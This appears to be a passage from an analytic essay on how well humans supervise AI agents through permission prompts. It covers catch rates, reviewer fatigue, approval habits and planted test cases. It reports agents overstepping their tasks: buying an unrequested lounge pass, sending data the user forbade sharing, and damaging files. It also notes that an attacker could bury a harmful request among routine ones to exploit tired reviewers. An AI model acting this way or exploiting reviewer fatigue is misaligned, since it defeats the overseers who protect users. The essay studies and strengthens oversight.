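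Two other experiments found much higher catch rates. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests, half of which were unsafe. In one unsafe request, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it has filled with raw invoice data the user had said not to share.

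| Experiment | How common the bad actions were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 1 in 2 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 1 in 2 | 75.8% |

The tasks and participants differed too, so the table does not isolate the effect of rarity. It does show that a catch rate measured on one kind of request is a poor guide to another. The last two rows come from the same experiment, with 20 people in each group. The longer prompt repeated the user's original restriction, listed the earlier steps and stated their combined effect. Sensitivity was about 1.8 with the longer prompt, up from 1.3, so people who saw it were better at telling bad requests from good ones and were not just refusing more often. They also took twice as long, with a median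 of 33.2 seconds per decision instead of 16.3. Most of the gain came from the added information, since a plain log of the same facts raised the catch rate to 67.5%. The further improvement with the longer prompt could be due to chance.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The 3% figure alone does not prove that people approve requests by reflex. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of them all. Users may also reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Even so, the difference suggests that people exercise more judgement over a plan, which describes many actions in terms of the task they care about.

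Many requests never reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 43% of command-line users have written rules that in practice allow almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

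Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

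That may be right, but users who approve each step can object by refusing a request, and once they switch approvals off, they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions would then rise even if people supervised no more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Preventing harm was also not among the five most common reasons for interrupting. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The number of interruptions therefore cannot replace a measure of the share of mistakes that users catch.

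### Whether the correction is better

A supervisor who can take the controls has to correct mistakes as well as notice them. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how quickly each action would lead to success. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and the low end of that range is barely above chance.

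Entire takeovers were not much more reliable. In 30.1% of them, the arm ended up further from its goal than when the person took over. By the same estimates, a person's corrective action took about 3.2 times as long to lead to success as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in prerecorded demonstrations. Taking over a half-finished movement may be harder than starting one. The contractors in the apple task also made mistakes while steering, but they chose their own path from the start.

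The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and were much less likely to do so in response to a single bad action. That habit suits a robot arm fumbling with a cube, but not a delivery robot driving into the road, which can be hit by a van before its progress stalls.

These results measure speed, not safety, because nothing in the simulation could get hurt. A person who sensibly backed the arm away from a fragile object would score badly. The participants also had to steer with a simplified controller, and the reference policy may have favoured one of several good ways to grasp an object. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a learner should treat corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method rewards the robot for taking actions that people took, but keeps a separate estimate of the task's own reward so that the robot can still learn better actions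 than theirs.

### The price of a catch

If a reviewer spends t seconds on each request, a share p of the requests is dangerous, and the reviewer catches a share c of those, then

review time per catch = t / (p × c).

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to review, a person with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% has to review about 7,350 requests, or ten hours' worth, to catch one dangerous request. More than six others get through in that time. At the 5% catch rate from late in a session, each catch takes 28 hours, and 19 dangerous requests get through.

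More careful reading does not have to increase the time spent per catch. Suppose the rates from Hossain and colleagues also held when only one request in 1,000 was dangerous, which is optimistic. With the prompt that shows consequences, a reviewer would spend about 12 hours per catch, nearly the same as with the quick review, and would miss only one dangerous request for every three caught. But reviewing 100,000 requests would take 922 hours instead of 139.

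### Where to spend attention

A planner can make careful review practical by sending people fewer requests. In its February study, Anthropic used a model to classify almost a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a person reviewed only those, 100,000 actions would produce 800 requests, or about seven and a half hours of work at 33 seconds each. If all 100 dangerous actions were among them, one request in eight would be dangerous, and the reviewer would have much more reason to stay alert. But nobody would review an irreversible action that the model failed to flag.

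Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an agent whose guard either allows an action or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer is modelled as perfect for the first 25 requests, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per request to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. The benefit of checking less follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

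Asking people to set rules in advance can also fail to save their attention. Yan had some participants choose whether the assistant could do things such as spend money always, never or only with permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked overreach about 20 percentage points less often than people who were asked to approve every action.

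The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests asking for human judgement earlier and about larger decisions. For the delivery robot, a person could approve the day's route at the depot, when there is time to notice a weak battery and a railway crossing. The robot may still depart from an approved plan, so its steps also need an automatic check. Sudden dangers on the street require either a person who is already watching or a robot that can brake on its own.

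### Testing supervisors with planted cases

A company can test its supervisors under any arrangement by planting dangerous cases with known answers and counting how many they catch, as Anthropic did. For a software agent, the company can show supervisors a fake request that the program will never carry out. For the delivery robot, testers could push a foam dummy into its path on a closed road, with the robot set to brake on its own if the supervisor does nothing.

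Good tests resemble real dangers, come without warning and cover the whole shift, including the last hour. The company should also record how often the supervisor stops harmless actions, because otherwise someone who blocks everything would get a perfect score.

If a supervisor catches all 60 planted cases, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The company would need 300 catches in a row to support the 1% miss rate assumed for the delivery robot's supervisor. At ten minutes per staged hazard, that would take 50 hours, and a single miss would raise the requirement to about 470 cases. False permission requests take seconds each, so software companies have little reason to skip these tests.

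Testing supervisors can change how well they catch mistakes. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants ten more, the supervisor sees dangerous requests about 11 times as often and will probably watch more closely. The measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to make them permanent. Telling supervisors immediately whether they passed may also help, as feedback did in Mackworth's experiments.

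Planted cases also show how far a company can trust its supervisors' decisions as training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A blocker trained on the decisions of Anthropic's testers would have learned from labels that marked 86% of the dangerous commands as safe.
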